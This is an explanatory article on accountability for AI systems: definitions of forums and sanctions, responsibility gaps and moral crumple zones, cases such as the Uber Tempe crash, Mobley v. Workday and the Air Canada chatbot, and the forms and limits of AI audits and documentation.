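# Accountability for AI: what it is, how it works, and when audits and documentation become performative

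## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The idea developed in bookkeeping and government. Lawmakers and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to the companies that build AI systems and the banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies that use them to score borrowers, filter job applicants or rate staff. When such a system treats someone wrongly, accountability concerns who must answer for it, to whom, and with what possible consequences.

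*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the word "accountability" to Norman England. In 1085 William I required the property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect authorities to account to them, which reverses the original relationship. The word has also gained so many meanings that it is hard to use precisely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. A survey cited in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) found that between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term of the United States Congress from 2001 to 2006 had the word in their titles, but most hardly mentioned it again.

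That second article separates two ideas that political speech treats as one. An organisation has accountability as a virtue when it acts openly and fairly and takes criticism seriously. Accountability as a mechanism is an arrangement that lets someone else call the organisation to account after the fact. The virtue is very hard to measure because people disagree about what it demands, and the standards shift with role, period and political outlook. It is easier to check whether a mechanism exists. An AI company may be candid and conscientious even though no outside body has power over it, while a secretive company may face a regulator that can open its files. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021) notes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that popular calls for AI to be "more accountable" lean towards the virtue. The mechanism is more useful to someone harmed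 by an AI system, because it can work even when the virtue is missing.

### The accountable party and the forum

Bovens's definition of the mechanism has become the usual starting point in writing on AI. A relationship counts as accountability when seven things are true of it. There is an accountable party and a forum; the party is under an obligation; the obligation is to explain and justify; the thing it explains is its own conduct; the forum can ask questions; the forum can pass judgement; and the party may face consequences. (Bovens writes "actor" for the accountable party, and others write "agent".)

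The forum is a particular person or body, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, so an announcement to the general public doesn't meet the definition, however much it discloses. The obligation may be a legal duty, but Bovens also includes informal pressure and duties an organisation takes on voluntarily, such as agreeing to an audit (an examination against stated criteria). Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a ruined career or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. They need not come from the forum. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, can usually only expose a failing and suggest an improvement, but parliament then puts pressure on the minister, and the minister on the agency. Bovens does require that some sanction be possible, even if no one ever imposes it, because otherwise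 the party is only providing information.

Most public bodies face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He sorts forums into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones, each with its own criteria. A public hospital that uses AI to read scans might have to answer to a court about negligence, to an inspectorate about procedure, and to a medical disciplinary board. An account that satisfies the inspectorate may fail in court. Bovens is least sure about the social forums, meaning interest groups, customers and the general public. They often have no organised way to pass judgement and no power to impose consequences.

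### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Responsibility has two common senses, and neither requires a forum. It can refer to the task a person is supposed to perform in the future, or to who caused a past failure and with what knowledge and intention. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a passenger leaves a seat empty on a bus and the two people on either side of it meet and later marry. The passenger is in some sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will demand an account of it.

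People can also be accountable without being at fault. As Lechterman points out, they answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. Some moral philosophers disagree and hold that one must be responsible for something before anyone can fairly demand an account of it. The looser view is more useful for AI. A bank whose software turns away applicants from one neighbourhood may not have intended this, but it holds the records, can change the software, and profits from the lending. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) accept such reasons in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. In their scheme, causing harm through a faulty action is almost always enough to make someone accountable, but a society may also designate a party for its wealth, its ability to explain, or its place in a hierarchy. This matters when so many people contribute to a system that no single person is plainly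 at fault.

Liability is legal exposure to the cost of a harm. It imposes a consequence but does not necessarily produce an explanation, since a company can settle a claim without saying what went wrong. A company can also owe an explanation when no court would award damages. Cooper and colleagues observe that the software industry has long asserted strong ownership of its products while disclaiming liability for them in its terms of service. They argue that these disclaimers do not reduce companies' moral duty to answer for their products.

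Transparency is the availability of information. Bovens considers it a precondition of accountability because a forum needs information to question conduct, but publishing information does not create a forum. Cranefield and Oren summarise Fox's scheme, which treats this distinction as a matter of degree. An institution that only gives access to existing information has an opaque kind of transparency. Accountability is "soft" when someone can also demand explanations, and "hard" when someone can sanction or compensate as well. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, subsidies and laws all steer conduct without requiring anyone to justify their actions to others.

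Most of these writers place accountability with people and organisations. Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it shifts the duty from developers, owners and operators onto something that cannot have duties. Helen Nissenbaum, one of those colleagues, had earlier compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human intervention. They argue that accountability is a status, like that of a company director, which institutions confer on those they expect to justify themselves and bear consequences, and that no one can sue or imprison a program. Lechterman reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders disagree, holding that an AI system can be accountable because people can sanction it by modifying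 or deleting it. Yet an organisation decides whether to delete its software, and a forum can still ask that organisation why it ran the software.

### The parts of the relation in a loan decision

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, analyse Bovens's relation in more detail. They start from delegation, in which someone hands over a task or a power and whoever exercises it owes an account. Three conditions must hold. The first is recognised authority. The one who delegates grants the authority to act, and the accountable party accepts that the forum may call it to account; otherwise any report it makes is voluntary. The second is interrogation, meaning scrutiny from outside, because a party that answers only to itself is not accountable. The third is that the forum's monitoring must limit the party's power, so that it cannot use what it has received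 just as it pleases.

Seven features then describe any particular case. The paper's example is a customer who challenges a loan decision that a bank made with the help of AI.

| Feature | Question | The bank's loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Granting a loan |
| Range | About what? | The algorithm that evaluates creditworthiness |
| Accountable party | Who? | The bank using the AI |
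| Forum | To whom? | The customer |
| Standard | According to what? | Non-discrimination, which the algorithm's data violate |
| Process | How? | A request for an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | Possibly a revision |

The range decides how much the bank has to explain. If a complaint covers the creditworthiness algorithm, the bank has to explain its choice of data and its testing, whereas a complaint about one refusal might end with just a letter. The standard matters even more, because without a rule against discriminatory data, the customer could obtain a complete explanation and still have no ground for complaint. Bovens's seven elements do not mention a standard, but other writers have added one. In *Mapping accountability* (2013), the political scientist Staffan Lindberg holds that accountability requires measurable expectations. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications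 built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), includes standards among five elements that must all be present. These accounts do not settle where the standard comes from. Lechterman argues that it must come from outside accountability, which checks compliance with norms once people have agreed on them and can expose only the grosser wrongs while norms are still in dispute.

The forum is the weakest entry in the table. The customer can ask, but a revision follows only "possibly", and the example names nobody who could order one. The entry also fits the theory loosely, because Novelli and colleagues assume for simplicity that the forum is the party that delegated the power, and a loan applicant has delegated nothing to the bank. Lechterman draws a helpful distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A party owes *agent accountability* to those who gave it its task,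 and *forensic accountability* for wrongs, under general moral and legal standards that apply without a contract. His example is the World Bank, which two political scientists found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a lender's board may receive flawless reports on the model's default rates while the applicants it wrongly refuses have nowhere to appeal.

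Novelli and colleagues add four goals that an accountability regime can serve. Compliance means bringing conduct into line with the standards, for instance by testing the loan data for bias before launch. Report means keeping the records that make an explanation possible. Oversight means that an internal auditor, a supervisor or a court examines that evidence, and enforcement determines the consequences. Lawmakers tend to stress some of these goals and leave the rest to others. Novelli and colleagues call a regime that lacks one of the four a surrogate, not an invalid one. The emphasis depends largely on timing, with attention going to compliance and preliminary checks before anything has gone wrong, and to report and enforcement afterwards. They found that the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, favoured prevention. An applicant whom the bank has already refused would care more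 about report and enforcement.

### From delegation to an updated system

The seven features say who stands where. Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, sets out the order in which things happen, as a chain of seven stages:

1. Someone delegates a task to an AI system, a stage that also covers designing, deploying and maintaining it.
2. A forum requests an explanation.
3. The party responsible for the system responds.
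4. The two sides debate the response.
5. The forum passes judgment.
6. The forum imposes a sanction, which can be positive or negative.
7. The developer updates the system.

Kun draws this as a Markov chain, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each with a probability attached. Some arrows lead back to earlier stages, because if the judgment is incomplete, the parties return to debate or the forum makes a new request. Others skip stages, because a question alone may prompt a developer to change the system before anyone has judged it. Kun makes the update a separate stage because Kun sees improving future behaviour as the purpose of reward and punishment.

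Real accountability processes skip stages. In 2020 a team of researchers examined pymetrics, a company whose software screened job candidates for client firms. The company supplied the information the team requested, and the researchers reached their verdict among themselves, so there was no debate stage. Publication was the only sanction, and pymetrics had 30 days to address any negative finding before then, but the company passed.

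In a harder case, the Houston school district rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm based on their pupils' test scores, and used the ratings in decisions on dismissal and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software had arrived at the ratings. Accountability failed at the response stage because the district owed an explanation it could not give. The teachers eventually won in court and the district stopped using the algorithm, about a decade after introducing it.

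### Is answering enough?

Kun argues that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." On this view, understanding what an AI system did does not change the imbalance of power between its operators and the people subject to it. The prospect of a sanction makes the accountable party turn up, accept the judgment and change something.

Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature, gives a less demanding definition with five conditions: an accountable party; a domain in which it has some discretion; a forum; the forum's right to demand information and justification; and the forum's right to sanction the party for failing to provide them. A right to punish the decisions themselves gives the forum more leverage, but he does not count it as part of the concept. His example is the ombudsman, who can go to court if an office refuses to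 answer but typically has no power to penalise what the office did if it answers fully.

So the two agree that some sanction is essential but disagree about its purpose. A few scholars leave sanctions out altogether. Lindberg makes a good objection, that officials would then disclose only as much as they felt comfortable disclosing, which amounts to holding themselves to account. He also criticizes Bovens for preferring the word "consequences" because "sanction" sounded too legal and left out rewards. Lindberg argues that "sanction", in proper English, never meant only punishment.

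The disagreement matters in practice. Suppose a law requires lenders to test their loan software for discrimination and publish the results, and fines those that don't publish, but imposes no consequences for a bad result. This law meets Lindberg's conditions, even though a lender could publish proof of discrimination every year and keep lending as before. Under Bovens's definition, whether the law provides accountability depends on whether the published figures could harm the lender, for example by driving away customers or damaging its reputation. Kun's rule is less strict than it sounds, because he counts the announcement of the pymetrics findings as a sanction, and by that reasoning a lender's own published figures might count too. Lindberg's minimum explains how an ombudsman can be a forum, but it is too easy to pass as a test for AI systems, because a person refused a loan is harmed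 just as much when the bank describes the decision frankly.

### Penalties, remedies and the odds of getting one

A sanction for a harmful decision may do nothing for the person harmed. Sanctions penalise the wrongdoer, while remedies stop, reverse or compensate the harm, or prevent its repetition, and one often occurs without the other. A regulator may fine a bank and leave the rejected applicant without a loan, while an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still, as Bovens notes, be very effective in securing redress. The literature does not always separate the two. Cranefield and Oren, for example, reproduce a list of remedies for failed public services that includes sanctions on the responsible parties alongside correction of the error, compensation and guarantees of non-repetition. In Houston, dropping the algorithm spared teachers any further ratings but did not by itself restore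 a job or pay rise that a teacher had already lost.

A remedy comes at the end of a sequence in which every step depends on the one before, so a process that looks respectable at most of its stages can deliver very little. Some invented figures show the arithmetic. Suppose that faults in AI systems have harmed 1,000 people, one person per fault. The chance that someone finds a given fault is 0.6. The chance that a fault, once found, reaches a forum with power over the organisation is 0.5. The chance that this forum then acts is 0.2, and the chance that its action brings a remedy to the person harmed is 0.5. These are conditional probabilities, each one assuming that the previous step has happened, and the overall chance of a remedy is their product:

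0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

Auditors and complainants find 600 of the faults, 300 of those reach a forum with power, the forum acts on 60, and 30 people get a remedy.

Better auditing might raise the probability of detection from 0.6 to 0.9, in which case 45 people in 1,000 would get a remedy. Even perfect detection would raise that to only 50 if nothing else changed. If detection stayed at 0.6 and the forum's rate of action rose by the same 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, 75 people would get a remedy. If the rate of action rose to 0.8, 120 would. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a given increase helps most at the stage where the probability is lowest.

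The calculation assumes that changing one stage doesn't affect the others, but it could make them either worse or better. If the forum has staff for only 60 cases, sending it 450 instead of 300 lowers its rate of action to about 0.13 and leaves the number of remedies at 30. But stronger evidence might make a regulator that had been afraid of losing more willing to act. The figures also leave out deterrence. Bovens observes that many organisations anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust their policies beforehand. A forum that seldom acts but clearly could may therefore prevent harms that the figures don't count.

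## Who has to answer when an AI system causes harm?

People can't demand an account until they know whom to ask, and several parties could usually be responsible for an AI system. A company may have bought its software from a vendor that built it on another firm's model, while an employee approves each result. Helen Nissenbaum examined this problem in 1996, when most software still followed rules a programmer had written, and named four barriers to accountability for computer systems.

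*Many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone to account when many people contributed to an outcome. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Investigators found software errors, missing hardware safeguards, weak testing and a manufacturer that was slow to believe hospitals. *Bugs* become a barrier when developers treat errors as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. The *computer as scapegoat* is when a clerk says "the computer made a mistake", which tends to end the conversation. *Ownership without liability* is her name for the software industry's disclaimers, described above.

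Cooper and colleagues updated the four barriers in 2022 for systems that learn from data. Machine learning involves more people, since a developer may start from a model that someone else trained on data that a third party collected. It also makes errors easier to excuse. A programmer can often trace a conventional bug to a line of code and fix it, but a model with 95% accuracy is working as designed when it misjudges one person in twenty. A forum can still ask whoever decided that 95% was good enough for the purpose to explain that decision.

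Some lawmakers have started to address the use of AI as a scapegoat. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create cases in which nobody is responsible. On the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that keeps learning after release changes its behaviour in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict. Blaming either would therefore be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. It differs from the problem of many hands because it could arise even if one person built and ran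 the machine alone.

The main reply is that someone chose to use the machine. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) treats automation as delegation and holds that delegating a task to software is still the delegator's own act. Even if a company cannot predict what its system will do, it knows that it cannot, and it can explain why it used the system anyway.

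This reply doesn't close the gap completely. A developer might test a system carefully and release it for good reasons, and the system might still kill someone through a failure nobody could have anticipated. The developer can justify the release, but the victim's family may find that no one did anything wrong. So Matthias may be right that some harms leave nobody to blame, but someone can still be accountable for them, since accountability doesn't require fault.

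It can also be hard to tell who made a decision. The same paper describes a hypothetical personnel officer in a public agency who rates job applicants with software. Managers encourage the officer to use it in every case, allow little time for anything else and provide poor training, so the officer uses it for posts it doesn't suit. The officer can give honest reasons when asked, but they are of little use because the officer doesn't know the tool's limits. Punishing the officer would not achieve accountability either, because the managers and the software company also shaped the decision, and a rejected applicant may have no right to an answer from them.

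### The moral crumple zone in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the officer's a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts focused on the errors of operators and pilots.

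On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for automated driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one some months earlier.

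Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and gave almost no reasoning. One plausible explanation is that criminal negligence is easier to prove against one driver, whom a camera had filmed looking down, than against a company whose decisions were spread over many engineers and managers. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

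The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to do so because of distraction by a mobile phone. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision, so the blame was not simply misplaced. But the Board also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency, a known hazard for anyone who monitors a machine that rarely fails. Both Vasquez and Uber had real control over the outcome, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

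### Responsibility along a supply chain

Uber at least designed the self-driving system and employed the operator. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) studies AI hiring software, where different companies often fill these roles. One firm supplies the parser that extracts information from CVs, another supplies the model that ranks candidates, and the employer sets the score below which the system rejects people.

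US discrimination law developed on the assumption that the employer controls how it evaluates people. But an employer that uses a vendor's AI tool often gets only a high-level summary of it, while the vendor keeps the details as trade secrets. The vendor understands its algorithm but may not know how an employer has configured it, or the race and age of the people the tool scores.

Sharma and Molamohammadi identify four resulting problems, which they call convolutions:

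- **Evaluation:** discrimination may appear only when components interact, so tests of each component miss it.
- **Attribution:** once someone has detected discrimination, no party sees enough of the process to find its cause.
- **Remediation:** the employer has the legal duty to correct the fault but cannot alter the model, and the vendor cannot alter the employer's settings.
- **Accountability:** no single party has both the visibility and the control needed to make the whole system fair.

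Some invented figures show how the first two can arise. Suppose a vendor tests its ranking model on 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women at the default pass mark, and 50 of each pass. An employer with too many applications then raises the pass mark for everyone. Now 20 men pass but only 12 women do, because the women's scores cluster more tightly around the middle. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's, well under the 80% that US guidelines treat as a warning sign of discrimination. The vendor can point to its test, and the employer to its use of the same pass mark for everyone.

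The paper draws on a literature review and three laws, not a study of a working system, so it shows how these problems can arise but not how often they do. It also claims that the parties could not overcome them even with full cooperation, because no single actor would see enough. That seems too strong, since the paper also recommends an audit of the whole system, which would combine the parties' knowledge. Much of the difficulty comes from contracts and record-keeping, which companies can change. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that specify who corrects which fault and how quickly, and logs of the software version and pass mark used for each decision. Without such logs, it may be impossible to establish the cause of a rejection a year later.

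### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California will help decide whether software vendors have to answer to job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

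Workday argued that the federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and that it only sells software. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and other federal courts had held that a third party becomes such an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it. Rejecting applicants is a traditional function of employers, and Lin held that it makes no difference whether the third party uses people or software to do it.

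Most software companies would still fall outside this rule. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet, discards everyone over 40 and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider is an agent, because their products take no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

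Lin also asked Workday's lawyers to suppose that a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who use it have no idea. The lawyers conceded that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. Without the agent theory, Lin concluded, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The law would have created this responsibility gap, and a court could close it by reading "agent" to cover vendors. The theory does not release the employer. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, regards employers as responsible for bias in tools that others supply.

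At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order did not find that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of *disparate impact*, which allege that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. Private plaintiffs have since become more important to such claims. The EEOC had supported Mobley, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement.

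In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," according to HR Dive, a trade publication. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling on job applicants before the case ends.

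The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 by another judge in the case, Laurel Beeler. Workday had published a fact sheet stating that it tests its AI for bias, but Beeler held that it did not have to hand over the testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. Nor did Workday have to produce its customers' records on applicants, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract makes the customer the owner of that information, which puts it outside Workday's control.

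In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Their filing cites more than 356 million applications made through Workday's recruiting product in 2024, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI scored them, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled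 a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison could damage the plaintiffs' case if it holds up, although matching descriptions from applicants are weak evidence of whether rejection rates were equal. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it. This point is weaker because the customers hold the applicant records and Workday did not have to produce them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The agent theory lets applicants sue Workday, but they still have to prove what its software did to them.

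### Could the AI system itself be accountable?

The "agent" in Lin's ruling is Workday the company, not its software. Air Canada came close to arguing that its software was responsible instead. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

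Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline never developed its argument in detail.

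Responsibility is easy to assign for a chatbot on a company's own website, but harder for an AI agent that works for days, makes purchases and gives instructions to other agents, because the person who set the task may know little of what it did. Supporters of legal status for such systems point out that the law already treats companies as persons, although companies have no minds. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If each system had its own insurance or compensation fund, a victim could claim against it without first establishing which of the many parties involved had made the mistake. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly because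 a system with something to lose would have a reason to keep its agreements.

Opponents of legal personhood for AI answer that companies are run by people whom a court can question and punish. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that firms could use electronic persons to avoid liability, by assigning risky work to a system with few assets and leaving it to face the claims. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. Another objection is that deleting or fining today's systems has no clear deterrent effect unless the people who run them also lose something. This is stronger than the objection that no one can imprison a program, since no one can imprison a company either.

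The case for a compensation fund is stronger than the case for legal personhood for AI systems, and a fund can exist without personhood. A law could require the companies that build or deploy AI agents to insure them. Insurance would pay victims just as quickly and leave those companies accountable. If the system were the only accountable party, the victim might receive money, but the people able to change the system would not have to explain why it failed.

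## What can an audit or a document show about an AI system?

Once people know who has to answer for an AI system, they need evidence to question that party effectively. The job applicants suing Workday, for example, still lack the records that would show how its software scored them. Audits and documentation are the two main sources of this evidence. An audit produces findings or an opinion on whether a system or organisation meets the stated criteria. Documentation consists of written accounts of a system, usually by the company that builds or uses it.

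### The steps of an audit

An auditor first settles the scope of the audit. For software that a bank uses to decide on loans, this means choosing which model, version and loans to examine. A narrow scope can leave out the cause of a harm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hiring software that displays candidates across several pages, so that recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. An auditor who looked only at the scores the software gives candidates could miss this.

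The auditor next needs audit criteria, the standards for judging the findings. "The software should be fair" is too vague, because two auditors could examine the same system and disagree about whether it passes. A workable criterion might be that the bank approved women at no less than 80% of the rate for men over the past year. Even then, someone has to decide whether a loan at a very high interest rate counts as an approval.

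The auditor then needs access to the system or the bank's records. The auditor can either run the tests, which is called direct assessment, or check tests the bank has run, which is called indirect verification, for instance by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues, most of whom work for an auditing firm, favour verification, partly because auditors who run their own tests may not be independent enough to judge them. But a verifier depends on the bank's choice of tests and data, and they concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

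The auditor makes a finding on each criterion and publishes a report with an overall opinion. The process that Lam and colleagues propose ends with a certificate that the system passed or failed. A rejected borrower would also need the bank to correct any fault and someone to test the software again. If the bank updates the model a month later, the certificate would describe software that the bank no longer uses.

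### First-, second- and third-party audits

First-party auditors are employees of the organisation they audit. They usually have the best access and can catch a fault before release, but outsiders rarely see the results. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, and the public learned of this from the press in 2018. Second-party auditors are contractors or customers of the organisation, and third-party auditors are outsiders with no business tie to it. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

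Companies sometimes blur these categories. The examination of pymetrics described earlier was a second-party audit, because the company funded it and several employees co-authored the paper. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that many researchers signed an open letter objecting when pymetrics advertised the examination as a "third-party audit". HireVue, another recruitment company, hired an auditing firm and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

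Researchers also use these terms differently. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired outsider an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for people the organisation did not hire, including regulators. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as independent if strict safeguards prevent conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Someone who reads that an audit was "independent" therefore still needs to find out who paid for it.

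### What different levels of access can establish

An auditor with query access can submit inputs and observe outputs, as any chatbot user does. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this access. It provides evidence from the system itself rather than from the company's description of it, and the same test works on models with different internal designs.

An audit can be treated as a hypothesis test, a statistical method for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject a starting assumption. In an invented example, an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of loan applications to a bank's software. The applications in each pair are identical except that one applicant lives in the north of the city and the other in the south. In 960 pairs, both applicants get the same answer. In 28 pairs only the northerner gets a loan, and in 12 only the southerner does. The 40 differing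 pairs show that address affects decisions, but the auditor also wants to know whether the software favours the north. If it favoured neither side, each of the 40 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 1.7% of the time.

Whether that proves bias depends on how often the auditor is willing to wrongly accuse an even-handed system. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of doing so would report bias, but one who accepts only 1% would not. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption to a legal presumption. Here the auditor presumes the software is even-handed and has to prove otherwise, but a regulator could instead presume bias until the bank disproves it.

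Querying a system is a poor way to rule out rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each query, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%, so an auditor who sees 3,000 correct answers cannot confidently exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a system answering a million queries a day would fail 1,000 times daily. The calculation assumes that the auditor's queries resemble those of real users.

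An auditor with internal access to a lending model can see how close each refused applicant came to approval, and can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. This can uncover faults that would take far longer to find with ordinary queries. But the auditor can't learn from the model how loan officers use its output or who approved the software, and nobody can yet reliably work out a large model's reasons from its internal numbers.

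For those questions, the auditor needs the organisation's records, such as test results, complaints, approvals and emails. These can show what managers knew and when, which helps to determine whether they were negligent. But the records may be incomplete, and they are weak evidence of how the system behaves today unless someone also tests it. An auditor with all three kinds of access could find that the software favours the north, trace this to one variable, and show that a manager approved it after a warning.

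### Limited and reasonable assurance

Audits also offer different levels of certainty, which are named with terms from accounting. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low, then says whether the bank's software met the criteria in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the software failed the criteria.

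A clean report with limited assurance is weaker evidence than one with reasonable assurance, because the auditor might have found a fault by looking harder. Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee either, and it covers only the audit's criteria. An auditor could be reasonably sure that a bank published its approval rates correctly without judging whether the rates were acceptable. Deciding which errors are "material" is also harder for AI. Accountants have long experience of judging how large an error would mislead an investor, but AI auditors have no comparable agreement on how many wrongful refusals are too many.

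### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and logs

Auditors rely heavily on documents, and other people may have nothing else to go on. A document's usefulness depends on whether it addresses the reader's question.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The people who assembled a dataset | Developers who may train a model on it | Where did the data come from, and what are they suitable for? |
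| Model card | The model's developer | Developers and companies choosing a model | How well does the model perform, for which uses and groups? |
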